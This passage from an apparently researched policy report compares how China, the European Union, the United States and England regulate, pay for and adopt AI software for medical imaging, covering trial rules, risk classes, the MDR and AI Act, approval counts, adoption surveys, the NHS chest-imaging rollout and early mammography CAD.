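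The example's calculation assumes that specificity will be 5.5 points lower with the software, which would mean about 55 more false alarms for every 1,000 people without nodules. A product could therefore pass such a trial and still send many more healthy people for follow-up scans. The endpoint is finding nodules, most of which are not cancer, and a panel of senior doctors may decide which nodules are real.

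NMPA takes precautions against inflated results. Trial cases must not come from data the maker used to develop the software or its predecessor, and the maker must collect them consecutively from a set period instead of picking them. Readers should have different levels of experience. The guideline sets no minimum number of hospitals and allows other trial designs if the maker can justify them.

A published example from Shanghai is similar in scale. *多阅片者多病例设计在人工智能辅助阅片影像诊断试验评价中的应用* used about 200 CT scans from three hospitals to test software that finds rib fractures, with three doctors reading each scan. The doctors' area under the curve with the software was 0.958. The paper presents the study as an example of the statistical method and doesn't say that it supported a registration.

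NMPA has stricter trial requirements for software that works on live images. During a colonoscopy, the doctor's handling of the instrument affects the images the software receives, so the guideline calls for prospective enrollment in trials of polyp-detection software. In its example, each patient has two examinations in a row, one with the software and one without, in random order. The investigators compare how much the first examination found with and without the software. The trial needs 220 or 296 patients, depending on the endpoint. But only 9 of the 154 devices are for endoscopy, while 96 use CT. Zhang and Yan don't report how many trials enrolled patients prospectively, but the guideline gives makers of CT software little reason to do so.

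The 94% figure therefore shows mainly that Chinese makers of Class III software test it with doctors before sale, as American makers of detection and diagnosis software must. But China applies the requirement more widely. Some of its Class III products, such as coronary blood-flow calculators, would count as measurement software in the United States, where evidence of accuracy alone can be enough.

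A Chinese maker that runs a trial must also notify the provincial regulator beforehand, use hospitals registered for device trials and submit an ethics committee's opinion. Inspectors can check the records. Under the 2025 notice on trial inspections from NMPA (国家药监局), *关于发布医疗器械临床试验项目检查要点及判定原则的公告*, the agency refuses registration if they find that data are not authentic. These steps make fabricated results less likely, but they don't change what a study on stored images can show.

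### Where the rules have eased

The clearest change is the growth in Class II approvals. NMPA approved no Class II AI devices in 2020 or 2021, but they made up 3 of 26 approvals in 2022 and 7 of 20 in the first half of 2025. Zhang and Yan attribute this rise to the 2021 principles. Being in Class II makes a large difference, because a province reviews the product and about two thirds of Class II products need no clinical evaluation. Zhang and Yan say the exempt devices are mostly image processing software, and they recommend clearer criteria for exemption.

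The guideline still puts detection software in Class III, so the growing Class II share does not show that such software has become easier to register. The products that moved down never advised on a diagnosis. These classifications could change, because NMPA now revises its device catalogue once or twice a year. *Medical Device Regulatory Updates in China*, a presentation by Li, an NMPA official, reports that the agency adjusted 31 device categories in 2025, merging or downgrading some according to risk.

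In June 2025 NMPA issued ten sets of measures to support advanced devices, including AI (*Announcement of the National Medical Products Administration on Issuing Measures to Optimize*, 2025). It promised to simplify the application for a change when the maker improves performance without altering the core algorithm. Under the 2021 regulation, a maker must apply to register any substantial change that could affect safety or effectiveness, and the time limits are the same as for a new product. Wang dates the simplification to 2023 but cites the 2025 measures.

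Even when it takes effect, the simplification will do less than the American change control plan, because it would shorten the application for each change but not remove it.

Other measures would let makers register a function on several computing platforms with less paperwork, or use evaluation databases to test performance. NMPA also intends to study how AI devices are classified and adjust the classes as the technology matures. Much of the text commits the agency to "explore" or "research" a change, so it is better evidence of where policy is heading than of what makers can already do.

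### Use before the first certificates

China had rules on the use of diagnostic AI in hospitals about three years before it registered any such software. The health ministry's *人工智能辅助诊断技术管理规范* (2017) set minimum conditions for hospitals that used diagnostic software with a major influence on clinical decisions. Radiology departments needed doctors with at least five years of diagnostic experience, and the doctors using the software had to complete training at a centre designated by the province. The ministry also issued quality indicators for such software that year. The device regulator issued its review points for deep-learning software in 2019.

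This suggests that the ministry expected hospitals to use diagnostic AI, or knew that some already did, at a time when no AI imaging product had a certificate. The evidence is indirect because the rules defined the technology as software that clinical trials had shown to be effective, and did not count the hospitals using it. Some doctors must have worked with unregistered software in the trials behind the first approvals, though a study on stored images would not have affected anyone's care. Zhang and Yan's data start with the first approval, so they don't cover this period. It is not known how many patients' scans went through unregistered software before 2020, or whether any regulator objected.

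### Monitoring after sale

Zhang and Yan identified no safety-related recall of any of the 154 devices. They mention a US study in which 5.8% of AI devices had been recalled, and suggest that China's later start and differences in transparency may explain the contrast. Their caution is justified, because most of the Chinese devices had been on sale for less than three years and the search would have missed any unpublished recalls.

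The regulation makes the maker responsible for studying its device after sale. A certificate lasts five years, but renewal is a weak check because none of the grounds for refusal concerns how accurately the software has performed in hospitals. The regulator must renew unless the maker applies late, the device fails a new mandatory standard or the maker has not met the terms of a conditional approval. Renewal is also automatic if the regulator makes no decision before the certificate expires.

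张, 李 and colleagues (2022) had already identified supervision after sale as a weak point in *人工智能独立医用软件监管研究*, a study of how China supervises AI software. NMPA apparently agreed, since in its June 2025 measures it planned to define the types of adverse event for AI devices and specify which ones makers should report. Without such definitions, a hospital has little guidance on whether a missed nodule is a reportable event or an ordinary limit of the software. NMPA's plans for active monitoring start with cardiovascular implants rather than AI devices.

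Rules for inspecting manufacturers are further along. On November 10, 2026, NMPA's inspection center published a guide for inspecting companies that make AI software or devices with AI components, according to the trade site 医疗器械创新网's *《人工智能医疗器械检查要点》发布* (2026). The Beijing draft, which gives an idea of what such inspections cover, requires companies to document how they select and train the people who label images, and bars the same person from both labeling images and reviewing the labels. These checks can catch a badly built product, but they do not measure whether a well-built one has become less accurate on a hospital's new scanner.

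## The European Union: from light rules to strict ones and partly back

China put all AI software in its highest risk class and later moved some of it down, whereas the European Union began with light rules and tightened them. Until May 2021, a company could sell much of its imaging AI in the EU after certifying the software itself. A new law then required outside review for most of that software, and since late 2025 the EU has been easing parts of the new rules. Europe is therefore the closest thing to a before-and-after test of whether stricter rules delay products and improve the evidence behind them.

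### Self-declaration under the old directive

Under the Medical Devices Directive of 1993, a device's class determined whether anyone outside the company examined it. For Class I, the maker checked its own device against the legal requirements, signed a declaration and applied the CE mark. For Classes IIa, IIb and III, the maker needed a certificate from an outside organization called a notified body. It could choose a notified body in any participating country, and the CE mark was then valid in all of them.

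Much imaging software was placed in Class I because legislators had written the classification rules with hardware in mind. The rules mostly classified powered devices by the energy or substances they exchange with the body. A program that reads a stored CT scan exchanges neither, so its maker could argue that it fell under the rule that put all other powered devices in Class I. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare faces regulatory challenges* describes CE marking of software in 2016 and 2017 as "relatively unrestrictive".

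Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology: 100 commercially available products*, looked at 100 AI products that had the CE mark in April 2020. They found 32 in Class I and 53 in Class IIa, and could not establish the class of the other 15. As with lung nodule software, similar products for finding blocked brain arteries, flagging abnormal chest X-rays or measuring brain regions were in different classes, so one company had paid for an outside review while a competitor whose product did the same task had not.

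Some Class I products had been tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) lists iGradingM, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, as Class I since 2012. Scotland's national screening service has used it for more than a decade, and it is one of only seven products in the review with a study in which the software affected patients' care.

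*Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger, 2021) counted AI devices of every kind authorized between January 2015 and March 2020. It found 240 in Europe, 85 of them in Class I, and 222 in the United States. For radiology alone, it found 126 in Europe and 129 in the United States. On these figures, Europe's lighter rules gave it no clear lead in the number of imaging products. Its advantage was in timing, since most devices authorized in both places got the CE mark first.

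### Why European counts are uncertain

The European figure of 240 is probably too low. FDA publishes its decisions, so Muehlematter and colleagues found 91% of the US devices by searching databases. For Europe, they found 63% of the devices in the registers of six countries and other databases, and the rest in news articles, company websites and similar sources.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues compiled a list of 100 products from the exhibitor lists of radiology congresses, online marketplaces and news reports, then asked each company for its certificate or declaration. Companies supplied information for 74 of the products. The list grew into the Health AI Register, a public website that is now the main source of information on the European market, though companies can decline to appear on it.

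The EU's own database, EUDAMED, should eventually make this searching unnecessary. In 2020 it was due to open in 2021. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a 2024 study, looked up 14 Class IIb radiology products in EUDAMED and found no entry for Siemens Healthineers' prostate software, Annalise's chest X-ray program or Delft Imaging's tuberculosis detector, all on sale since 2020 or earlier. Registering devices and certificates became compulsory only in stages from May 28, 2026, with extra time for products already on sale, so a count taken from EUDAMED in 2026 would still miss some products. The module for reports of harm was not among those that became compulsory in May.

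*Applications of artificial intelligence in nuclear medicine* reports 265 products on the Health AI Register and 1,249 entries then on FDA's list, about 950 of them for radiology. These numbers can't be compared directly, because the register lists products, while FDA's list counts authorizations and includes hardware.

### Rule 11 and the outside review

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which the EU adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021, closed the gap for software with a new classification rule, Rule 11. Guidance from the European Commission explains that software rarely harms patients directly. The danger is that it gives a doctor wrong information, so Rule 11 grades software by the decisions that rest on it:

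- Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in Class IIa.
- It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery.
- It moves to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Class I is left for software outside these groups, apart from some monitoring software, which has its own line in the rule.

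Under the same guidance, computer-aided detection software is a medical device, so a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan is normally in at least Class IIa.

COCIR (2017), the trade association of the imaging industry, objected that the rule is based on how severe the harm could be, regardless of how likely it is. The objection is fair if the rule is read literally, since a lung nodule detector that misses a cancer could contribute to a death, which would put it in Class III with the riskiest implants. The Commission's guidance, published two years later, softened the rule by reserving the higher classes for cases where wrong information is "reasonably likely" to have such consequences. This takes probability into account but also makes the class a matter of judgment. Transpara is in Class II in the United States and Class IIb in Europe, where many other image readers are in IIa.

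The Commission revised the guidance on June 17, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). The new text covers software that a company adds to a device already on sale, according to a marked-up copy from the German industry association Pharma Deutschland. If a maker adds an image-analysis module to an existing viewer, the viewer's mark does not cover the module, which needs an assessment for its own risk class.

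For a Class IIa or IIb product, the notified body audits the company's quality system and reads its technical file, which includes the test results, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. For Class IIa, it may read the files for only a sample of the company's devices. It returns every year for a surveillance audit, and a certificate lasts at most five years. FDA reviews each imaging product before sale but does not normally review it again unless the maker changes it or something goes wrong. European oversight therefore continues for longer, but it can be less thorough for an individual Class IIa product.

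The clinical evaluation can use tests on stored images, so the MDR did not introduce a requirement like China's near-universal registration trial. The maker must also keep collecting clinical data after the product goes on sale.

### Waiting times and the long transition

Antonissen and colleagues write that the MDR made certification longer, more complex and more expensive. It is hard to say how much longer certification takes for imaging AI, because Europe has no equivalent of the FDA's public record of when each application was received and decided. In the Commission's surveys of notified bodies during the first years of the MDR, waits of more than a year for a new certificate were common, but the surveys covered devices of all kinds. Comparing these waits with the US median would also be unfair, because notified bodies assess the company's quality system as well. Unpredictability has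 been another complaint. The Commission issued a regulation in May 2026 that should make it easier for companies to plan launches and budget for certification, according to Irish Legal News' *Digital Health*.

The strict rules also took effect much later for products already on sale. The original transition would have ended in May 2024. In 2023, because there were too few reviewers for the devices awaiting review, the EU extended it to the end of 2028 for most software, including products that had been in Class I and now needed a notified body. To qualify, a company had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by that September. It also may not significantly change the product's design or purpose during the transition.

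That condition suits hip implants better than neural networks. A company selling a program under the old rules can either leave it unchanged until 2028 or improve it and need the new certificate at once. Some hospitals may therefore be running older versions than the makers could supply, although nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

The transition also explains why some products are still in Class I. Of the 35 eye-imaging products with a CE mark that Ong and colleagues found, 10 were in Class I, 23 in IIa and one in IIb. Most of the Class I entries could date from the directive, but two have later dates, 2023 for a glaucoma screening program and 2024 for one that estimates cardiovascular risk. These two are hard to reconcile with Rule 11 unless the dates record something other than first certification.

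### Fewer launches and more papers

Antonissen and colleagues found that the number of radiology AI products reaching the European market each year rose from 33 in 2019 to 44 in 2020, then fell to 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. They think the fall was likely due partly to the MDR and partly to a crowded market in which investors had lost interest.

The timing of the fall fits the MDR, but its size probably overstates the regulation's effect. Companies had good reason to release products under the directive before the deadline, which would have raised the figure for 2020 and lowered those for later years. The register may also be slow to include new products, because it depends on finding them. The later figure of 265 products suggests that the market recovered, but the increase from Antonissen and colleagues' 173 is not a count of new launches, because the register includes some products they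 had excluded.

The same surveys make it possible to ask whether evidence improved. Antonissen and colleagues repeated the 2020 search in March 2023.

| | 2020 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with a paper that goes beyond accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Any peer-reviewed paper, among the 85 products in both surveys | 39% | 81% |
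| Papers that go beyond accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Prospective papers | 19% | 16% |
| Papers independent of the maker | 49% | 45% |

The last three rows compare the papers in the first survey with the 421 that the second added, and none of the three changes is statistically significant. However, the share of studies using data from more than one hospital rose from 30% to 41%. A buyer in 2023 was therefore much more likely to find a paper about a given product, but the paper was no more likely to show an effect on doctors' decisions or patients' health.

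The biggest improvement came among the 85 products already on sale under the directive by April 2020, so the MDR may not explain it, even though it asks for clinical evidence on every product. Those products had three more years to be studied, and papers on a product accumulate over time. Some of their makers may have commissioned studies to prepare for MDR certification, but the surveys can't separate that effect from the effect of more time on the market.

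The 88 products that appeared only in the second survey are a better test. Judging by the published percentages, about half of them had a paper, compared with 36% of products in the first survey. That is a real improvement among younger products, but the MDR can have had little direct effect on it. Only 4 products were launched in 2022, the first full year under the MDR, so most of the new products must also have entered the market under the directive. A convincing test would compare products certified under the MDR with products of the same age certified under the directive, which neither survey does.

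### The AI Act on top of the MDR

Device makers also face the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on August 1, 2024. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. By moving most imaging software out of Class I, Rule 11 therefore also makes that software high-risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Software that legitimately remains in Class I avoids both the outside assessment and the high-risk classification.

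The added duties cover the quality and governance of training data, risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, information for users, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and monitoring after sale. Many of these overlap with the MDR, which already requires risk management, documentation and monitoring. The duties on training data and logging are more distinctive.

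The duties were due to apply to devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to go further. According to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, Parliament wanted to move medical devices from Section A of the Act's first annex, where the duties apply directly, to Section B, where they would apply to makers through the device law. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep devices in Section A, and the political agreement of May 7, 2026, adopted the Council's position.

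The law as enacted, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), follows that agreement. Devices stay in Section A and remain high-risk, and the duties now apply from August 2, 2028. Industrial machinery did move to Section B. Four other provisions matter for imaging AI:

- By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be limited because device law already gives equal or better protection. It may not lower the overall level of protection.
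- A product first sold before the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, which may catch software in some public hospitals.
- An AI feature that only adds convenience or speeds up work no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. This helps makers of scanners with minor AI features. It does little for a nodule detector sold on its own, which is itself the device.
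- Notified bodies already designated under device law may assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from July 27, 2026.

The second provision repeats the problem with the MDR's transition. A company may lose the exemption if it improves its software after August 2028, but keeps it if it leaves an ageing version alone.

In December 2025 the Commission also proposed revising the MDR. The proposal would adjust Rule 11 so that software with little effect on patients is not placed in a high risk class. It would also let notified bodies accept planned software changes in advance, much as FDA does with change control plans, and let regulators test new approaches in supervised "sandboxes" (Al-Faruque (2026), *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, citing a Commission official). The device law would become the main framework for medical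 AI, which is close to what Parliament had wanted from the omnibus. Negotiations were still under way in June 2026.

### The dispute over double rules

The device industry argues that the MDR already sets demanding requirements for safety and performance, so a parallel set adds paperwork without making products safer. The industry association MedTech Europe warns in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the overlap risks slowing patients' access to new technology, and asks legislators to put the AI requirements into the MDR instead. Gerard Hanratty, a lawyer quoted in Browne Jacobson's *EU AI Act application for high-risk AI medical devices delayed* (2026), expects companies to seek authorization elsewhere if compliance gets too complicated. He would put more effort into surveillance after sale, to check that software still works as intended as it changes.

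The slump in launches after 2020 gives this argument some support, but it is evidence about the MDR. The AI Act's duties for devices have not begun, so they could have delayed products only by making companies cautious in advance. Hanratty's trade of less review for more surveillance would also depend on a monitoring system that Europe is still building.

In the preamble to the 2026 regulation, the legislators who kept the duties argue that AI brings particular risks, such as bias, unpredictable behavior, weak robustness and lack of transparency, and that the AI Act adds to device law on these points without repeating it. Makers may build the AI checks into the risk and quality systems they already run. Published research on CE-marked products does show a lack of transparency. In the studies of eye-imaging software that Ong and colleagues reviewed, only 52% of the datasets came with patients'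 ages, 51% with their sex and 21% with their ethnicity, so an outsider often can't tell whether a program works equally well for everyone. Notified bodies may have seen fuller data.

The two sides differ less on substance than they appear to. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, points out that moving devices to Section B would have transferred the AI requirements into the MDR, so developers would have had to prove the same things. A single notified body can already check a product against both laws in one procedure. The two sides still disagree mainly about who writes the detailed rules, whether companies must document the same thing twice, and whether notified bodies need a second designation.

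Team-NB is most worried about the designation of notified bodies, which it expects countries may not be able to start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess every new or changed product, with technical standards also running late. The 18-month window for existing notified bodies closes in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin.

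## From approval to hospital use in the three markets

In 2024 the United States authorized about five times as many AI devices as China did. The EU has no comparable official count. The American lead is smaller after accounting for where the applicants come from, and neither country's total measures how many hospitals use the software.

### What the 2024 counts include

The US total for 2024 depends on who counted and when. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) gives 168 devices, based on the copy of FDA's list available in May 2025. IntuitionLabs found 235 decisions from 2024 on the September 2026 version and also quotes an industry count of 253. The figure of 168 is probably too low, since FDA adds some decisions to the list late. The other two counts are 5.2 and 5.6 times the 45 Chinese approvals that Zhang and Yan found for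 2024.

Part of the gap comes from different inclusion rules. The FDA's search for AI-related terms can pick up a CT scanner that uses a neural network to sharpen its images. Zhang and Yan searched two fields of each Chinese registration, the product's structure and its intended use, and kept devices in which AI is a core component. The registration for a Chinese scanner with the same feature might not mention it in either field.

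New versions add to both totals but probably don't explain most of the gap. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, traced the 1,430 entries on the FDA's list up to the end of 2025 to 576 manufacturers, about 2.5 each. China's 154 approvals belong to 67 manufacturers, about 2.3 each. The main difference is that far more companies apply in the United States.

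Of the 168 devices in the May 2025 count, 97 came from companies outside the United States, including 14 from China. The median review took 151 days for foreign companies and 172 days for American ones, a difference that could be due to chance. All 45 approvals found in China went to manufacturers located there. If American companies' 42% share of the 168 devices also holds for the fuller total of 235, they obtained about 100 authorizations in 2024, a little over twice China's 45.

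The US market is also 25 years older, so American makers have more existing products to update and more predicates to cite. About two thirds of the predicates for devices cleared in 2024 were themselves AI devices, and the median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years. China granted 45 approvals in its market's fifth year, close to the US average of about 48 a year from 2016 to 2019.

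Finally, a company may decide that a market isn't worth the cost of entering. Wang, relying on a consultancy's estimate, puts the Chinese market for lung nodule software at 250 million yuan, or roughly $35 million. With 14 approvals already granted, a market of that size might not attract many more makers even under lighter rules.

### The same product in two markets

Following one product through two regulators avoids the problem of how devices are counted, although the maker still chooses where to apply first. Muehlematter and colleagues found that most AI devices authorized in both Europe and the United States by early 2020 got the CE mark first. Ong and colleagues give the dates for two of these devices, which check retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease.

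| Product | Maker | CE mark | US decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore in the US | Digital Diagnostics (US) | 2013 | 2018, 2021, 2022 |
| EyeArt | Eyenuk (US) | 2015 | 2020, 2023 |

The American companies behind IDx-DR and EyeArt could therefore sell in Europe five years before they could sell at home. The evidence that FDA wanted for the intended use is a more likely reason for the gap than self-declaration in Europe, because Ong and colleagues list IDx-DR in Class IIa and EyeArt in Class IIb, which both need outside review. IDx-DR detects disease beyond the mild stage, and FDA authorized it to give a screening result without a clinician reading the photograph. EyeArt also looks for disease that threatens sight. This explanation is hard to confirm because only FDA publishes details of the trials behind its decisions, and the dates don't show when each company applied.

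Of the 36 eye-imaging products in the review, 35 had the CE mark and 3 had US authorization, including AEYE-DS, the only one without the CE mark. But across imaging AI as a whole, the US total is larger, so a comparison based on one specialty can mislead.

Seven of the 36 eye products had no published study of their performance, and all seven were on sale in Europe. All three US products had at least one published prospective study. European clinics got IDx-DR and EyeArt years before US clinics did, but they could also buy several products whose accuracy outsiders could not check. Three US products are too few to prove that the FDA's requirements led to better evidence, and companies willing to apply to the FDA may have more money for research.

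There is less evidence on the United States and China. Wang, citing a 2024 study by Liu, Yu and Dillon, reports that seven devices were authorized by both the FDA and the NMPA, with the US decision typically coming 8 to 14 months earlier. Wang attributes the delay to different regulatory pathways but doesn't name the devices, so readers can't check where each maker applied first.

That gap is shorter than we would expect from the usual timetables. Han and colleagues put a Chinese registration with a clinical trial at 36 months or more from start to finish, while a US 510(k) takes about five months once the maker has completed its studies. A company that started both at the same time would probably wait more than 14 months between the two decisions, unless its American studies were also slow. Perhaps the seven makers started earlier in China, or used some of the same reader studies for both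 regulators.

Seven is also a small share of the 59 Chinese approvals in the same study. Around 50 of those products had no US authorization, and their makers may never have applied for one.

### How many clinicians use the software

Lee and Youn warn that "authorization is not adoption". Records of adoption are much poorer than records of authorization, because no regulator requires hospitals to report what they use. Researchers rely instead on surveys, which differ in whom they reached and what they asked. *ROECSG report* covers radiation oncology, the specialty that treats cancer with radiation, in the United States. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a review of Italian research, includes a survey of radiologists in Lombardy. *The collaborations among healthcare systems, research institutions, and industry on artificial intelligence* (Ye, Ma and Abuhashish, 2026)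 re-analyzes an earlier national survey in China.

| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 80 radiation oncology staff, mostly doctors and physicists | Current use: 85% |
| Lombardy, Italy, 2024 | 232 radiologists | Daily use: 36% yes, 39% no, 25% unsure |
| China, earlier survey | 5,142 clinicians from 2,135 hospitals | Any use so far: 20%; had only heard of AI products: 74% |

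These percentages can't be used to rank the three markets. The American respondents came from professional meetings and mailing lists, which attract people already interested, and *ROECSG report* attributes its high figure partly to this. Most of these respondents used software that outlines organs and tumors for treatment planning. It saves tedious manual work, and a doctor can see at once whether the outline is right, so its popularity is weak evidence about software that looks for disease.

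In China, Ye and colleagues report a response rate of 99.9% (5,142 of 5,148 questionnaires), which is implausibly high for a national survey of doctors. The organizers sent the form electronically through professional societies and contacts, so the 5,148 probably counts only the people who opened it. The survey may also be out of date. Lung nodule screening was by far the most common use, and 63% of the clinicians complained that there were no legal guidelines for using AI in clinical work. Both findings suggest that the market was at an early stage, in which case use is probably higher now.

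The questions also set very different thresholds for use. A Chinese doctor who had tried a nodule detector once would count as a user, while an Italian radiologist had to use AI every day. The quarter of Italian radiologists who were unsure whether they used AI may work with scanners or viewing software whose AI features are not labelled. Among the Italian users, 30% called AI decisive and 27% called it ineffective.

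Company figures are also hard to match to approval dates. The Chinese company 医策科技, which makes software for reading cervical cell slides, received its Class III certificate in early 2026. By July, 经济参考报 was reporting that the product had generated nearly 10 million diagnostic reports in China and abroad and was in use at hundreds of Chinese institutions. The diagnostic reports are unlikely to all date from the few months after certification. Some probably came from other countries, and some may have come from earlier use in China on a different legal basis. If so, deployment in China began before the authorization an analyst would count.

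Software can also run on every scan without changing many diagnoses. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, about a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. Of these, 51% trusted the tool when it agreed with their own reading, but only 2 (3%) trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. Only 19% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Such software can add most when it disagrees with the radiologist, but these radiologists were inclined to overrule it in those cases. A radiologist who distrusts a warning may still take a second look, so the tool could help catch some bleeds anyway.

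### Who pays

American hospitals and doctors bill insurers by procedure code. If no code covers the software, the clinic pays for it out of the ordinary fee for the scan. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, granted its first add-on payment for AI in 2020, a temporary one for Viz.ai's stroke triage software. A billing code for retinal photographs that software reads on its own followed in 2021, three years after FDA authorized IDx-DR for that use. A fee can also spread software faster than the evidence justifies, a common criticism of Medicare's payment for early mammography software.

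In China, the health insurance regulator's 2024 price guidance for radiology lets hospitals use AI to assist with an examination but not charge extra for it, so they have to pay for it from other funds. Wang puts the average subscription at about $30,000 a year for a large hospital. The rules may be loosening for other specialties. According to 经济参考报, 医策科技 hopes that new national price items for pathology, introduced in 2026, will let hospitals charge for its software per case, and expects this to replace one-time purchases with routine use.

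European public hospitals generally buy software through tenders and pay for it from their own budgets or special government funds. A maker with a CE mark therefore still has to win a contract, often against several competitors that also have the mark.

### A worked case: chest software in the English NHS

A program in England's National Health Service (NHS) shows how long the remaining steps can take even when the software is authorized and funded. The United Kingdom is no longer in the EU but accepts the CE mark. In mid-2023 NHS England announced £21 million for software that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. The money went to 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 of the 124 acute trusts, the organizations that run hospitals. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed ten of the networks through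 interviews, meetings and documents, and studied three of them in depth.

| Step | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Signing contracts | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied in depth |
| First use on patients | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites; July 2024 to January 2025 in the three networks |
| Trusts using the software | 66 | 24 by November 2024; 43 by June 2025 |

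Even the earliest sites needed about ten months from the launch of the fund, and 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the software nearly two years after it. The median FDA review in 2024 took 162 days, a little over five months. Shortening a review of that length by a month or two would have made little difference to a patient at one of the late trusts.

Buying the software took much of the time. Suppliers first had to join a national list by showing that they met the rules on medical devices, data protection and cybersecurity. Each network then ran its own competition and received between four and nine bids. Panels of radiologists, IT specialists and managers scored the bids, but some members doubted their ability to tell the products apart, and others struggled with the volume of technical documents. Every network then had to deal with queries from losing suppliers, including some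 legal challenges. The networks could not sign contracts on behalf of their trusts, which delayed preparations by several more weeks.

Only 2 of the 16 suppliers that bid won any contracts in the ten networks. The other 14 had met the same national requirements, so hospitals can have very little variety even when many products are authorized.

Installation then had to happen trust by trust, because the trusts used different systems for storing images and writing reports. One network avoided this because its systems were already standardized. Another standardized them during the program, which will help with later products but delayed this one. Each trust also had its own forms and committees for approving patient safety and data use, and some committees met rarely. Before going live, staff tested the software on old images and then ran it in "shadow mode", where it processes new scans without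 affecting care. These checks may catch problems that a regulator can't see, such as poor performance on a hospital's own scanners, so some of the delay was useful.

Ramsay and colleagues found that dedicated project managers sped up deployment considerably. Where there were none, clinicians and IT staff did the work on top of their usual jobs.

Some of the senior clinicians worried about legal responsibility and asked who would be accountable if a condition were missed. The training did not cover this question, but it stressed that staff should complete their own reading before looking at the software's result and that the human reading takes precedence. This rule protects against blind reliance on the software, but it also means the software can help only readers who are willing to reconsider.

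The same research group later studied the software in use, and three of its members discussed the results in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). Where the group could measure it, the software moved about 90% of the X-rays that looked highly suspicious for cancer to the front of the queue. Patient follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others, and results were better where CT scanners had spare capacity. Overall costs fell slightly, but the gain in health, measured in quality-adjusted life years, was negligible. One trust had to stop using its software because the supplier went bankrupt.

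The UK government is more enthusiastic. In June 2026 it promised £20 million to bring the software to every English trust by 2029, up from about half. Its *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* credits the tools with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for more than 4 million people. The NHS takes about 7 million chest X-rays a year, so the 4 million probably includes everyone whose X-ray went through the software, whether or not they got an answer sooner. The announcement also says analysis now takes an average of 4 days, compared with 8 days before for the most complex cases. That is a before-and-after comparison, whereas in the randomized LungIMPACT trial Woznitza and colleagues found faster reports but no faster cancer diagnoses.

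Better local data could help to settle the disagreement, but the trusts are poorly equipped to supply it. NHS England made the release of funds conditional on baseline data, yet *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8 of 11 networks had submitted any. Many trusts could not link their X-ray records to later scans and diagnoses without extra staff. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, was surprised that so few could monitor the software's effects, and that this ability had apparently played no part in choosing which sites to fund.

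## Computer-aided mammography in the United States after 1998

The first imaging software that US clinics adopted widely marked suspicious spots on mammograms. The FDA authorized it in 1998 through premarket approval, its strictest route, and by 2012 radiologists were using such software on most US screening mammograms. American researchers know much more about this software because registries in several states matched screening records with cancer diagnoses, whereas many of the English trusts could not link their chest X-rays to later diagnoses.

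### How the software marked a mammogram

The ImageChecker M1000, made by R2 Technology in California, digitized mammography films with a laser scanner and searched the images for two signs of cancer, calcifications and masses. *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* (Hardin, 1999) describes the method. The program marked possible calcifications with a triangle wherever three or more tiny bright points lay within about 2.5 mm of each other. For masses, it searched for the edges of larger bright patches and for bright spokes radiating from a center, and put an asterisk on those that scored above a threshold.

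The radiologist had to read the films unaided first, then look at the software's marks on a monitor and recheck those places on the films. Used in this order, the marks could increase the number of women called back for more tests but not reduce it.

### The evidence behind the approval

FDA received R2's application on December 16, 1997, and approved it on June 26, 1998 (FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database), after its advisory panel had unanimously backed it (The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*). FDA (1998) said the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in every 100 to almost 88.

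Much of the case for the software rested on old mammograms. In *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, Burhenne (2000) collected 427 earlier mammograms from women whose cancer was later found at screening. Panels of radiologists who did not know the outcome judged that 115 of them should have led to a callback. The software marked the cancer on 89 of these, so Burhenne concluded that it could have prevented up to 77% of the misses. Fourteen radiologists called back 8.3% of women before their clinics installed the software and 7.6% afterward, which suggested that it did not increase false alarms.

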